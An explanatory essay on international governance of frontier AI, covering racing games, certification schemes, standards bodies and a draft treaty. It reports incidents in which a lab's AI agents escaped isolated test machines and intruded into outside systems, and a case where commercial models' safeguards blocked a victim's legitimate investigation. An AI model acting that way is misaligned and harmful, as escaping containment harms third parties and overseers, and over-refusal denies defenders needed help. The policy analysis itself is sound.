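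The United States could order its own labs to prevent accidents that harm people abroad and to notify the victims, so cross-border harm does not automatically require an international rule. But it may have too little incentive to do so. For example, a precaution might cost American labs $40 million a year and prevent $100 million of damage, of which $30 million would fall in the United States. A government that counted only its own country's costs and benefits would reject the precaution, because the country would spend $40 million to save $30 million. Rejecting it would leave the world $60 million a year worse off. An agreement can fix this if each state accepts some costs for the others' benefit. But Australia has no frontier lab to restrain in return, so it would have to offer something else, such as access to its market.

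Australia had some power to respond to the Medicare portal breach on its own. Albanese set up a taskforce to examine whether anyone had committed an offence, and the government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to members of parliament at an October hearing where Anthropic also appeared. A country whose market matters to labs can probably impose its own duty to report. But OpenAI has staff and customers in Australia, and a lab with neither would have less reason to obey. If every country wrote its own rule, a lab whose agents had accessed servers in thirty countries would have to satisfy thirty laws while still working out what had happened. A common rule on notification would help both governments and labs,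 and it wouldn't require anyone to slow AI development.

### The fear of regulating alone

Rules that do slow a lab down raise a different problem. Suppose two states, A and B, have frontier labs. Each can restrain its labs, for example by holding back every model until it passes strict safety tests, or let them race. The illustrative scores below show how good each outcome is for each state, with A's score first.

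| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between restraining their AI labs and racing. If B restrains its labs, A gets a payoff of 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining its labs and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained their labs. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of mutual restraint would not last on its own, because each state would gain by breaking it.

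Racing alone could be worth 2 instead of 4. A's leaders might have concluded that an unsafe model would probably do its worst damage at home, or that B would catch up before the lead was worth much. B's leaders might have reasoned the same way.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best to restrain its labs if B does the same, but it still does better to race if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the states reach depends on trust. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will restrain its labs. Restraint then gives A an average payoff of 3p, and racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Restraint is better for A if 3p is greater than p + 1, which is true when p is above one half.

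In the first game, an international agreement needs to include a penalty for racing. If other countries cut off trade with a state that raced alone, and this reduced its payoff by two points, from 4 to 2, the first game would turn into the second. In the second game, the states mainly need information. If inspectors could detect racing early enough for the other side to recover some ground, so that restraining alone was worth 0.5 instead of 0, A would need only one-third confidence that B would restrain itself. Llerena uses this kind of reasoning when he argues that uniform international rules would spread safety practices, since each side would know that its competitors were more likely to comply.

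Repetition can help even in the first game. If each state restrains its labs until the other races, and then races in every later round, restraint is in each state's interest as long as each round counts for at least a third as much as the one before. But many people who worry about an AI race think the winner might gain a permanent advantage. If they are right, there may be no later round in which to punish a state for racing.

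Speeches by heads of state are poor evidence of which table better describes the real situation. In both tables, each state scores higher when its rival restrains itself, so each has a reason to praise restraint whatever it plans to do. It would be more useful to know how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trails the best closed ones by six or seven months in cyber capabilities. This suggests that a state racing alone would have only a short advantage, which supports the second table. If labs' internal models begin to speed up research so much that a six-month lead keeps growing, the first table becomes more realistic.

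It also matters who is harmed when a race goes wrong. OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI as well as Hugging Face, and the company quarantined the research model and delayed some of its most advanced training. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the attack had forced a pause in training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals, which is not what the first table predicts. Still, a company protecting its own servers is weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought its national security depended on winning.

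The best evidence would be a state making a sacrifice, such as slowing its own labs or opening its data centres to inspectors on the condition that its rival did the same. So far the two leading powers have taken less demanding steps. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May to start official talks on AI, the first since 2024. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also describes growing distrust. The American treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and Alibaba banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database listed what it described as a backdoor.

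The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) mentions a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents. Sharing news of accidents slows neither side, so a state might agree to it in either game. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The short lead and the damage at home suggest the game in the second table, but both governments are acting as if they might be in the first.

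### Labs and models that move

The relocation argument, familiar from tax and banking, is that if one country tightens its rules, companies will leave. The country then loses the jobs but still faces the risk. For AI, the strength of the argument depends on which parts of a company would move.

A lab would achieve little by moving its head office to avoid national rules. The European Union's rules apply to anyone who sells there, so a lab could not escape them by registering in Singapore. A home government can also regulate what its companies do abroad, as the United States does when it prosecutes them for bribing foreign officials. California has had the strictest frontier AI law of any American state since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco. Their staying is only weak evidence that labs won't move, because complying with that law costs them very little. A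 licence that could delay a model by a year would give them a much better reason to leave.

Training is easier to move than a head office, because labs rent most of their computing power and could rent it in another country. They would still need a site with enough electricity and tens of thousands of advanced chips, and few countries have one ready. The United States also restricts exports of these chips, which gives it some control over where large training runs can happen. If a government applied its rules to the company wherever it trains, as well as to the data centre, the company would have much less reason to train elsewhere.

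A model's weights can be copied to another country in an afternoon, and no national regulator can recall them once a lab has published them. Publishing the weights therefore puts a model further beyond a regulator's reach than moving the lab abroad would. Even an international agreement among twenty countries would not stop the spread of a dangerous open-weight model if a capable lab in a twenty-first published one. Few countries have such labs for now, and the United States and China matter most. As the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls, the agreement would need more members to have the same effect.

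### The case for relying on national law

All five developers in Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity are American or have an American parent. Congress could pass one statute requiring them to contain their agents during tests, report an escape within three days and notify every victim, in any country. That statute would have covered every incident described above, and federal courts could enforce it against people and servers within their jurisdiction. It would also end much of the race, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI compete mainly with one another, and a federal rule would slow them all equally without any diplomacy.

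Congress has not passed national rules for frontier AI labs. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, written before Trump's order of June 2026, Goldstein expected the deadlock in Washington to last for years and urged the companies to organise their own safeguards. Individual members of Congress have had to rely on letters. After the July incidents, Greg Casar, a Democratic representative, asked OpenAI for its logs. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) called the company's response "insufficient" because it had not released them. A week later, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

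But this reply doesn't help the case for a treaty, which would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate and usually a statute as well. Politicians who can't agree on a statute are unlikely to manage both. Supporters of international rules therefore need a reason that would still apply if Congress passed national rules.

National rules might not be enough because an American statute would not bind Chinese labs such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to Xiao, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model shocked Silicon Valley by coming so close to the American frontier. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities" to those of the models that attacked Hugging Face. If the gap in cyber capabilities stays at six or seven months, people could be downloading such a model in early 2027. It could take somewhat longer, because OpenAI's research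 model may have been ahead of anything on the market. The United States could forbid American companies to use such a model, but it could not stop a careless user in a third country from giving it a task and an internet connection.

China could also pass its own law, and its regulator already controls which chatbots reach the Chinese public. In principle, two national laws could restrain nearly all of the world's frontier labs without a treaty. But rules strict enough to slow the labs would return each government to the situation in the second table, where it restrains its own labs only if it expects the other to do the same. An agreement is worth having here mainly because it could give each government good reason to expect that.

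Open-weight models also help defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial frontier models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim's investigation from an attacker's work. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own servers. Xiao cites this as evidence for international cooperation and writes that the Chinese model helped to contain the incident. Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis, but that was still valuable because it took hours instead of days. A worldwide ban on publishing capable models would have denied Hugging Face this tool without affecting the attacking model, which OpenAI had never released.

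A second alternative to a treaty is for a large market to export its rules, often called the Brussels effect when the market is the European Union. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so a lab that has to test a model before selling it there will probably test the one it sells everywhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the EU's code of practice. Exporting rules works best when they cover how a lab builds and tests a model, and less well when they cover things the lab can vary by country, such as filters or launch dates.

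A regulator that controls sales can block a dangerous product, but the models behind the 2026 Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions were internal, which makes them a difficult case for this approach. The European Commission reportedly plans investigations that would test whether its powers cover such models. If they do, European law could achieve much of what a treaty would, at least against companies with large European revenues. A Chinese lab that gives its weights away has less to lose from exclusion from the European market.

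The last objection is that governments might agree on the wrong rules and then be unable to change them, which is a serious risk. The Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in 2024, exempts most research on systems that are not yet available for use. Two years later, agents escaped during that kind of research. If the convention had set the global rules for frontier labs, its parties would now have to renegotiate it, and an amendment would take effect only after all of them had accepted it. New York, by contrast, rewrote its law before the law took effect. Separate national rules also let governments compare results, so other countries need not repeat a mistake made in Brussels or Beijing.

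Waiting also has drawbacks, since a treaty can take years to enter into force and the labs will keep developing AI in the meantime. The risk of locking in a bad rule is greatest for technical details such as compute thresholds and test methods, which go out of date quickly. A duty to tell a foreign government promptly that an agent has been inside its systems carries much less of that risk. Xiao suggests that the United States and China begin with designated contact points for AI emergencies. Other countries could do the same without agreeing on what a frontier model is, and a lab that needed to warn Australia could then use a contact point instead of a public mailbox.

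## How would an international standards body for frontier labs work?

Contact points would let governments warn one another after an accident but would not make labs any safer beforehand. Several researchers have proposed an international body that would set minimum standards for frontier labs. Labs could keep building new models as long as they met the standards. Other proposals would cap or pause development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), for example, recommends a treaty with a conditional pause.

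### Certifying states instead of labs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme called jurisdictional certification. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify that a state regulates its labs adequately, and other states would restrict trade with any state that failed. Each government would regulate labs using the powers it already has over companies on its territory, which avoids the problem that a lab cannot join a treaty. The IAIO would not license or fine labs itself. The scheme leaves out military AI because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to take much longer.

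The IAIO would first write a minimum standard with national regulators. Trager and colleagues sketch one with three kinds of licence. A lab would need a licence for each model above a compute threshold (they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP), and would have to describe the data, training method and hardware before it started training. It would also need a company licence, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too, and its operator could not rent computing power to an unlicensed lab.

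Those two numbers are consistent, since 1,000 of the chips in the earlier training-run example would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. But the compute threshold has quickly become outdated. A lab with 100,000 such chips would now cross it in seven hours, and the European Union's threshold is ten times as high. Trager and colleagues expected that regulators would have to keep adjusting it.

Each government would then write the standard into national law and give a regulator the power to enforce it. Auditors from the IAIO would check that the law matched the standard and that the regulator could enforce it reliably. If the standard included licensing, no state would pass the audit today, because none requires a licence to train a frontier model.

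States that passed would receive a certificate. Certified states would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states AI chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, which every government would prefer to leave to another. If the restrictions were already part of each member's law, governments would have to make an effort to avoid enforcing them. The proposal acknowledges that if one large market left, others could drop the restrictions too.

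States could do all this without a treaty, since each would change only its own trade law. The IAIO could be a United Nations agency or an independent non-profit like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names.

### One certified state and one uncertified state

Suppose two countries, Norland and Estmark, each have a frontier lab with annual sales of $10 billion. Both pass the same licensing law. Norland hires 150 engineers and inspectors to enforce it. When they find that a new model's agents can break out of a test environment, they withhold the licence until the lab fixes the problem. Estmark gives the work to six officials who have never tested a model and approve every application within a day.

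The two countries look identical on paper, so the IAIO's auditors have to examine what the regulators have done. They certify Norland but refuse Estmark, and publish their reasons for the refusal. Certified states then close their markets to Estmark's lab and to products built on its models, and stop selling chips to Estmark.

Whether Estmark gives in depends on how many states have joined. Suppose proper regulation would cost its lab $500 million a year in testing and lost sales. If the lab makes 40% of its sales in certified states, exclusion costs it $4 billion a year, and its managers will probably ask their own government to hire more inspectors. If it makes only 3% of its sales there, exclusion costs $300 million and the lab is better off without the certificate. Certification saves the lab money once certified states account for more than 5% of its sales. A small group of states could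 still have a lot of influence if it included the few countries that make advanced chips.

The same pressure would apply to models that a lab never sells. Under jurisdictional certification, a state that failed to supervise such models could lose its certificate, and its labs would then lose foreign sales of their other products. An ordinary import ban does not affect a research model that stays inside the company, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July 2026.

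But the import ban would be hard to enforce. If a carmaker in a third country uses Estmark's model to write braking software, the finished car will show no sign of it. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Certified states could probably exclude a well-known chatbot but would miss many of the products made with it. If Estmark's lab published the model's weights, they would have no seller to exclude.

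A poorer country without a frontier lab might want a certificate so that it could buy chips for a data centre, but it might not be able to afford 150 specialists. Trager and colleagues would let it ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, while its own government imposed any penalties. They also want states without frontier labs to have seats on the governing board. Technology transfer is another possible inducement. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, lists it among the functions of a proposed world AI organisation, alongside standards and incident reporting.

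Board seats would be contentious. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, reserves places on its board for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule would give the United States and China a reason to join the IAIO, but other states would then have grounds to suspect that the organisation served the countries it was supposed to check.

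### The models in aviation and money laundering

Trager and colleagues borrowed much of their design from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states. ICAO audits how each state supervises aviation and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an aircraft. National authorities enforce its standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related rules. An airline that wants to fly to the biggest markets therefore needs a competent regulator at home. ICAO also helps states that do badly in its audits. After its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

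This system did not prevent two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and regulators elsewhere had largely relied on the FAA's approval. An audit of a country's regulatory system is unlikely to catch a respected regulator that trusts a manufacturer too much. The danger is at least as great with AI, where the labs employ most of the experts on testing. Having separate national authorities did provide some protection, since China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did.

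The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 founded it in 1989 without a treaty. Its assessors grade a state's laws and review 11 practical outcomes to see whether the authorities use those laws effectively. The review of outcomes would have caught Estmark. States with serious weaknesses go on a grey list or a black list. FATF cannot fine anyone, but banks become wary of customers in listed countries, which makes payments and loans slower and more expensive.

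FATF has had less success with powerful states. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about who really owns companies, but did not put it on either list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist it over the next two years, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. Poor countries have less protection. Some banks have stopped doing business in them because checking each customer costs more than the business is worth.

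The IAIO would probably have the same difficulty. If the United States stayed out, the certified states would have to ban many of the world's most popular AI products, and they would still need chips designed by American companies. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no large AI power has a meaningful incentive to promote an arrangement the others could accept, and that most agreements would be worthless without the United States. Certification therefore offers little help in getting the United States and China to agree, and looks best suited to bringing in smaller states after one or both have done so.

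States might also agree only on rules that the least willing among them could accept. This matters less in aviation because ICAO's standards are minimums and many countries demand more of foreign airlines. If AI regulators did the same, a lab could face dozens of different requirements again. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which oversees testing of electrical equipment, avoids this by forbidding its members to repeat one another's tests. That keeps trade cheap but makes it harder for a cautious country to be stricter than the rest. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states might start the scheme and admit others later. The founders could then set a higher minimum, though they would block fewer sales from any state that stayed out.

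### Belfield's four institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies more heavily on controlling chips. It describes four institutions that governments could build over years or decades.

National regulation would come first. At first, a lab would only have to notify its government before a very large training run. Later it would have to submit evidence that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually it might need approval. Regulators would audit data centres for secret runs and decide whether the lab could release the finished model. A company that refused oversight would not be allowed to accumulate the chips it needed.

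An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. Belfield models it on the IAEA and gives it the same two tasks of spreading a technology's benefits and guarding against its dangers. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would penalise states without a certified system of regulation by barring them from importing advanced chips. Every chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners had said.

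Belfield would use chips because so few companies can make them. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear supplier states control, whereas many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three. But Belfield acknowledges that the plan assumes progress will continue to come from more computing power. Better algorithms or more distillation would weaken the plan, and a state that learned to make its own advanced chips could ignore the threat.

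The fourth institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together at secure sites. Belfield thinks it would be safer and more legitimate than competing projects run by large technology companies or single states. It would also put enormous power in one organisation. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* considers a more complete version, an international monopoly on advanced AI. Monitoring could be less invasive than under an agreement that left several developers in place, but states might lose some sovereignty. The paper concludes that it is too early to tell whether a monopoly would be more feasible than the alternatives.

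A single project would depend heavily on the people in charge of it. If they hid a failed safety test, there would be no rival lab working on similar models that would be likely to find the same fault. The IAIO would have much less power, since it could publish bad audit results but not stop a training run. Even so, a certificate could be worth billions of dollars to a country's labs, so governments would have good reason to lobby the auditors.

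Labs and their host governments also worry that inspectors would learn the labs' secrets. Trager and colleagues would have home-country regulators inspect the most advanced labs, partly to prevent rival states from using the IAIO to spy on them. This would make the scheme easier for a leading state to accept, but outsiders would have to trust the American regulator's account of what it found at OpenAI, much as they once trusted the FAA's account of Boeing.

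### Frontier labs as high-security laboratories

Biology offers a precedent that relies less on trade. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain how labs develop and deploy frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. They had drawn a comparison with biological laboratories three months earlier in *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, published by Just Security. The World Health Organization publishes safety standards for work on dangerous pathogens. No treaty makes them binding, but many states have implemented them through their own laws and guidance. Scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens only in designated laboratories, and the required security rises with the estimated risk.

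A similar rule for AI would have applied to OpenAI's test in July 2026, when agents escaped from machines that the company had meant to isolate. A system of security levels would place such a test at the highest level. An outside inspector would have to confirm the isolation before the test began, much as an inspector checks a laboratory's seals and air filters before anyone brings in a virus.

The comparison is weaker for estimating risk. Biologists usually know something about a pathogen from earlier infections, but a lab may discover what a new model can do only after training it. A regulator would therefore have to assign a security level from a forecast, perhaps using training compute and test results from the previous model. If the forecast was too low, the model would already be running on inadequately protected machines when the lab found out. Regular tests during training would reduce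 that danger by letting the lab move to a higher security level before the run ended.

Martin and Kelly don't think voluntary adoption would be enough for AI, because labs and governments in a race have a reason to weaken voluntary guidelines just when the stakes are highest. They want binding rules enforced by an independent body, and ultimately a treaty or global institutions. They also point out that countries such as Canada cannot regulate labs that have no base there. Unlike the laboratory model, jurisdictional certification gives those countries a way to put pressure on the state where the lab is based.

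### Who would write the technical rules

Existing standards bodies are the obvious candidates. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose voting members are national standards bodies, has published more than 24,500 standards. It has the procedures and the international membership, but an ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop. Open-weight models are only about half a year behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, so people could download models far stronger than today's before a committee finished a standard for a cyber test. European committees' delays in writing common standards have already contributed to the EU's decision to postpone parts of its AI Act, Just Security reported.

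The magazine UN Today makes the same point about aviation, noting that its rules developed over decades, while frontier AI "is giving us a few years at best". It considers a comprehensive treaty unrealistic and proposes that the major powers instead agree on risk categories, evaluation standards and shared incident reporting one at a time.

An interview study from Oxford concluded that traditional standards bodies should set standards for settled matters and leave frontier issues to partners that can work faster. This division seems sensible. ISO could standardise the format of an incident report or the way a lab records who has had access to its weights, since neither is likely to change much between models. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons change whenever researchers find a better way to draw out its abilities, so a smaller group would have to keep revising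 them.

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, keeps its technical standards in annexes to its founding treaty. Its council can amend them by a two-thirds vote, and an amendment takes effect unless a majority of member states object within three months. A state that cannot comply must report how its practices differ from the standard. If an AI agreement put compute thresholds and test methods in similar annexes, states could update them without ratifying a new treaty each time.

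Someone would also have to notice when the standards needed updating. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from an American advocacy group, would require labs to report confidentially to the federal government every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, and to report important changes within four business days. ARI chose this subject because automated research is the development most likely to outpace any fixed schedule for reviewing standards. An international body could use reports like these to start a review early.

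The AI safety institutes would most likely be the faster partners. Belfield proposes building the international agency out of their existing network. The institutes would begin by testing models and comparing methods, then agree on common safeguards, and later monitor whether states kept to them and trial data centre inspections. Belfield's 2024 list of members included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and several EU states, but not China. More governments are building this expertise. Germany's new institute, inspired partly by the British one, will provide technical advice and support strategic risk assessment, according to LawAI, a research organisation.

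Safety institutes can revise a test in weeks and, unlike private auditors, do not need the labs' business. But most have no power to demand access to a model, so a lab that disliked their methods could stop cooperating. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would strengthen CAISI and make it the federal government's main institution for frontier AI safety. In her commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), Khan replied that the duties listed in the blueprint have to be met in order, because some of the most important depend on prerequisites that it does not state. A government that requires a safety test before it has anyone who can run one will end up accepting the lab's own results.

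The institutes could not inspect every lab and data centre themselves, so private auditors would probably do some of the work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. The auditors could themselves be checked, as they are in forestry, where more than forty organisations certify wood under the Forest Stewardship Council's rules and a separate accreditation body checks all of them. The council also gives environmental, social and economic interests equal votes in its general assembly, so timber companies cannot outvote everyone else. An AI standards body could copy both arrangements by having a safety institute accredit the auditors and by limiting the labs' share of the vote.

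### What the standard would contain

To be useful, a standard would have to specify tests in detail, because a lab told only to "test for serious risks" could choose an easy test. The standard would name the capability and the version of the model to be tested, and set a pass mark. It would also fix the test conditions, including whether testers switch off the model's safeguards, what tools they give it and how long they spend trying to get it to succeed.

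The lower the failure rate a pass mark allows, the more attempts testers need to verify it. If a model refuses all 300 test requests for dangerous biological help, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate of harmful answers is below about 1%. This is because a model with a 1% rate would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of refusing 300 independent requests. If users made 100,000 such requests, up to 1,000 could still succeed. In general, testers who see no failures need about 3/p attempts to show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below p, or about three million attempts for a rate below one in a million. Even then, the result holds only if the model behaves the same way with real users as it does in the test.

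The standard could measure security on an existing scale from RAND, an American research organisation, which defines five levels of protection for model weights. A lab at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached that level. Protection against the most capable states requires the highest levels. The standard would have to set the level each model needs according to how dangerous it is. It would also need rules for containing a model's agents, since protecting weights from theft does not stop an agent from escaping.

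What labs must report depends on how the rules define an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* shows that an incident without physical damage can fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's guidelines extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches, which closes part of the gap. An international standard could avoid the problem by listing events that labs must report even if they cause no damage, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to an outside system.

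Deadlines need similar care. A rule requiring labs to report intrusions within 72 hours of discovery would have cut OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion from 30 days to three, but it would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the intrusion. The standard would therefore also have to require labs to monitor their agents, perhaps with a maximum time for reviewing the logs of any agent that could reach the internet. It would also need to require labs to warn the government of the affected country as well as their own regulator.

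The conditions for release would determine what happens when a model fails a test. A lab might have to keep the model off the market until it had added safeguards and an independent tester had repeated the test. Publishing the weights should require a higher standard than selling access, because the lab cannot take them back. Internal use would need its own conditions, because a lab could otherwise use a model that had failed to help develop the next one.

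## What would a treaty to limit AI development contain?

Some researchers think a standards body would be too permissive, because no existing test can show that a model far more capable than today's would be safe. They have drafted treaties that would stop or pause development of the most advanced AI.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It sets out fifteen articles and explains the reasons for each. The agreement aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI expects catastrophe if anyone builds this with present methods.

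### A council of two

Article I of the draft treaty commits each member not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone within its borders from building it. Nobody knows how much more progress superintelligence would take, so members must also forbid work that would bring it materially closer. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Prosecutors could rarely prove that a lab intended to build it, so the draft presumes intent whenever a lab breaks the training limits without authorisation.

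Article III gives control to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, and the council acts only when both agree. A Coalition Technical Body under the council tracks chips, monitors training runs and keeps the technical definitions up to date. The body's director-general can change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect once the council agrees, and other members may only make recommendations.

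These rules would let the agreement keep up with technology much better than an ordinary treaty, but all other countries would be bound by limits that the United States and China could change without their consent. An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shared power more widely. Its council had 15 seats, ten of them elected, and decided most questions by majority vote. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can respond faster if fewer governments have to approve a change.

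A member that suspects cheating can request a short-notice inspection under Article X, but both council members, China and the United States, must approve it, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence agencies to watch each other. Article XI gives an accused member five days to explain itself. The council can then call for sanctions or order the member to give up chips, but China and the United States could each veto such an order against itself.

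### The thresholds in chips and days

Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers need permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. Further training of an existing model has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, which stops labs from avoiding the ban by building on an old model.

A thousand chips like those in the earlier examples perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, so they reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same sum for other clusters gives these times:

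| Chips | Time to 10²² FLOP (permission needed above this) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned above this) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at half their top speed and use less precise arithmetic, which is faster. Under those assumptions, 1,000 chips would reach the banned amount of computation in under 12 days, and 16 chips would take two years.

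The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would stop frontier training completely. With its estimated computing capacity at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have reached that limit in 24 minutes. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, so ChatGPT would stay online, but OpenAI could not train a more powerful successor. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods produce more capable models with the same compute. They describe their numbers as guesses that would need further study.

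Much smaller projects would also need permission. For example, a hospital group that wanted to train a model on X-ray images using 5 × 10²² FLOP, about two weeks' work for 100 chips, would have to report its code, data and compute estimate to the Technical Body, whose staff would get supervised access to the images. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the data centre and check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Both would have to approve the project in writing. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the Technical Body could pause the run. The draft allows exemptions or a presumption of approval for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work that the director-general considers safe.

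Labs could evade the limits by training on chips that nobody knew about, so Article V requires members to move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Articles VI and VII extend monitoring to chip factories and to how chips are used. If officials cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its operator must switch it off. Article XIII lets the Technical Body test models trained within the limits to determine when a threshold has become too high.

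Running an existing model would remain legal under the plan, which may be its most dated part. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for their use alone to advance the creation of superintelligence. They conceded that once models could substantially automate AI research, an agreement would have to control their use as well as their training, which would require more invasive checks. Labs now use models extensively in their own research, so negotiators starting today would probably need controls on use from the beginning.

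### Why the draft restricts research

A cap on training compute weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in less than four years 16 chips could do as much as 1,000 can today, and the agreement leaves clusters of 16 unmonitored. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

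Article VIII restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose models, into training across scattered sites, and into faster or more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body sorts this work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may fund, teach, publish or carry out. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, stays legal. Article IX requires each member to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

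Applications would be hard to separate from general methods. If the hospital group found a way to train its X-ray model with a tenth of the data, the same technique might work on a language model, and publishing it could then be an offence. The draft provides a secure channel for reporting such accidental discoveries. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. The courts have never settled whether that is compatible with free speech. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the compute cap effective.

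### States that stay out or leave

Members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to a country that did not join. Companies there could still rent monitored chips inside member states, though members could cut off that access too. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. Article XII authorises "protective actions" as a last resort, which include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These may target members as well as outsiders. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and stop once the threat has gone. Members agree in advance not to retaliate.

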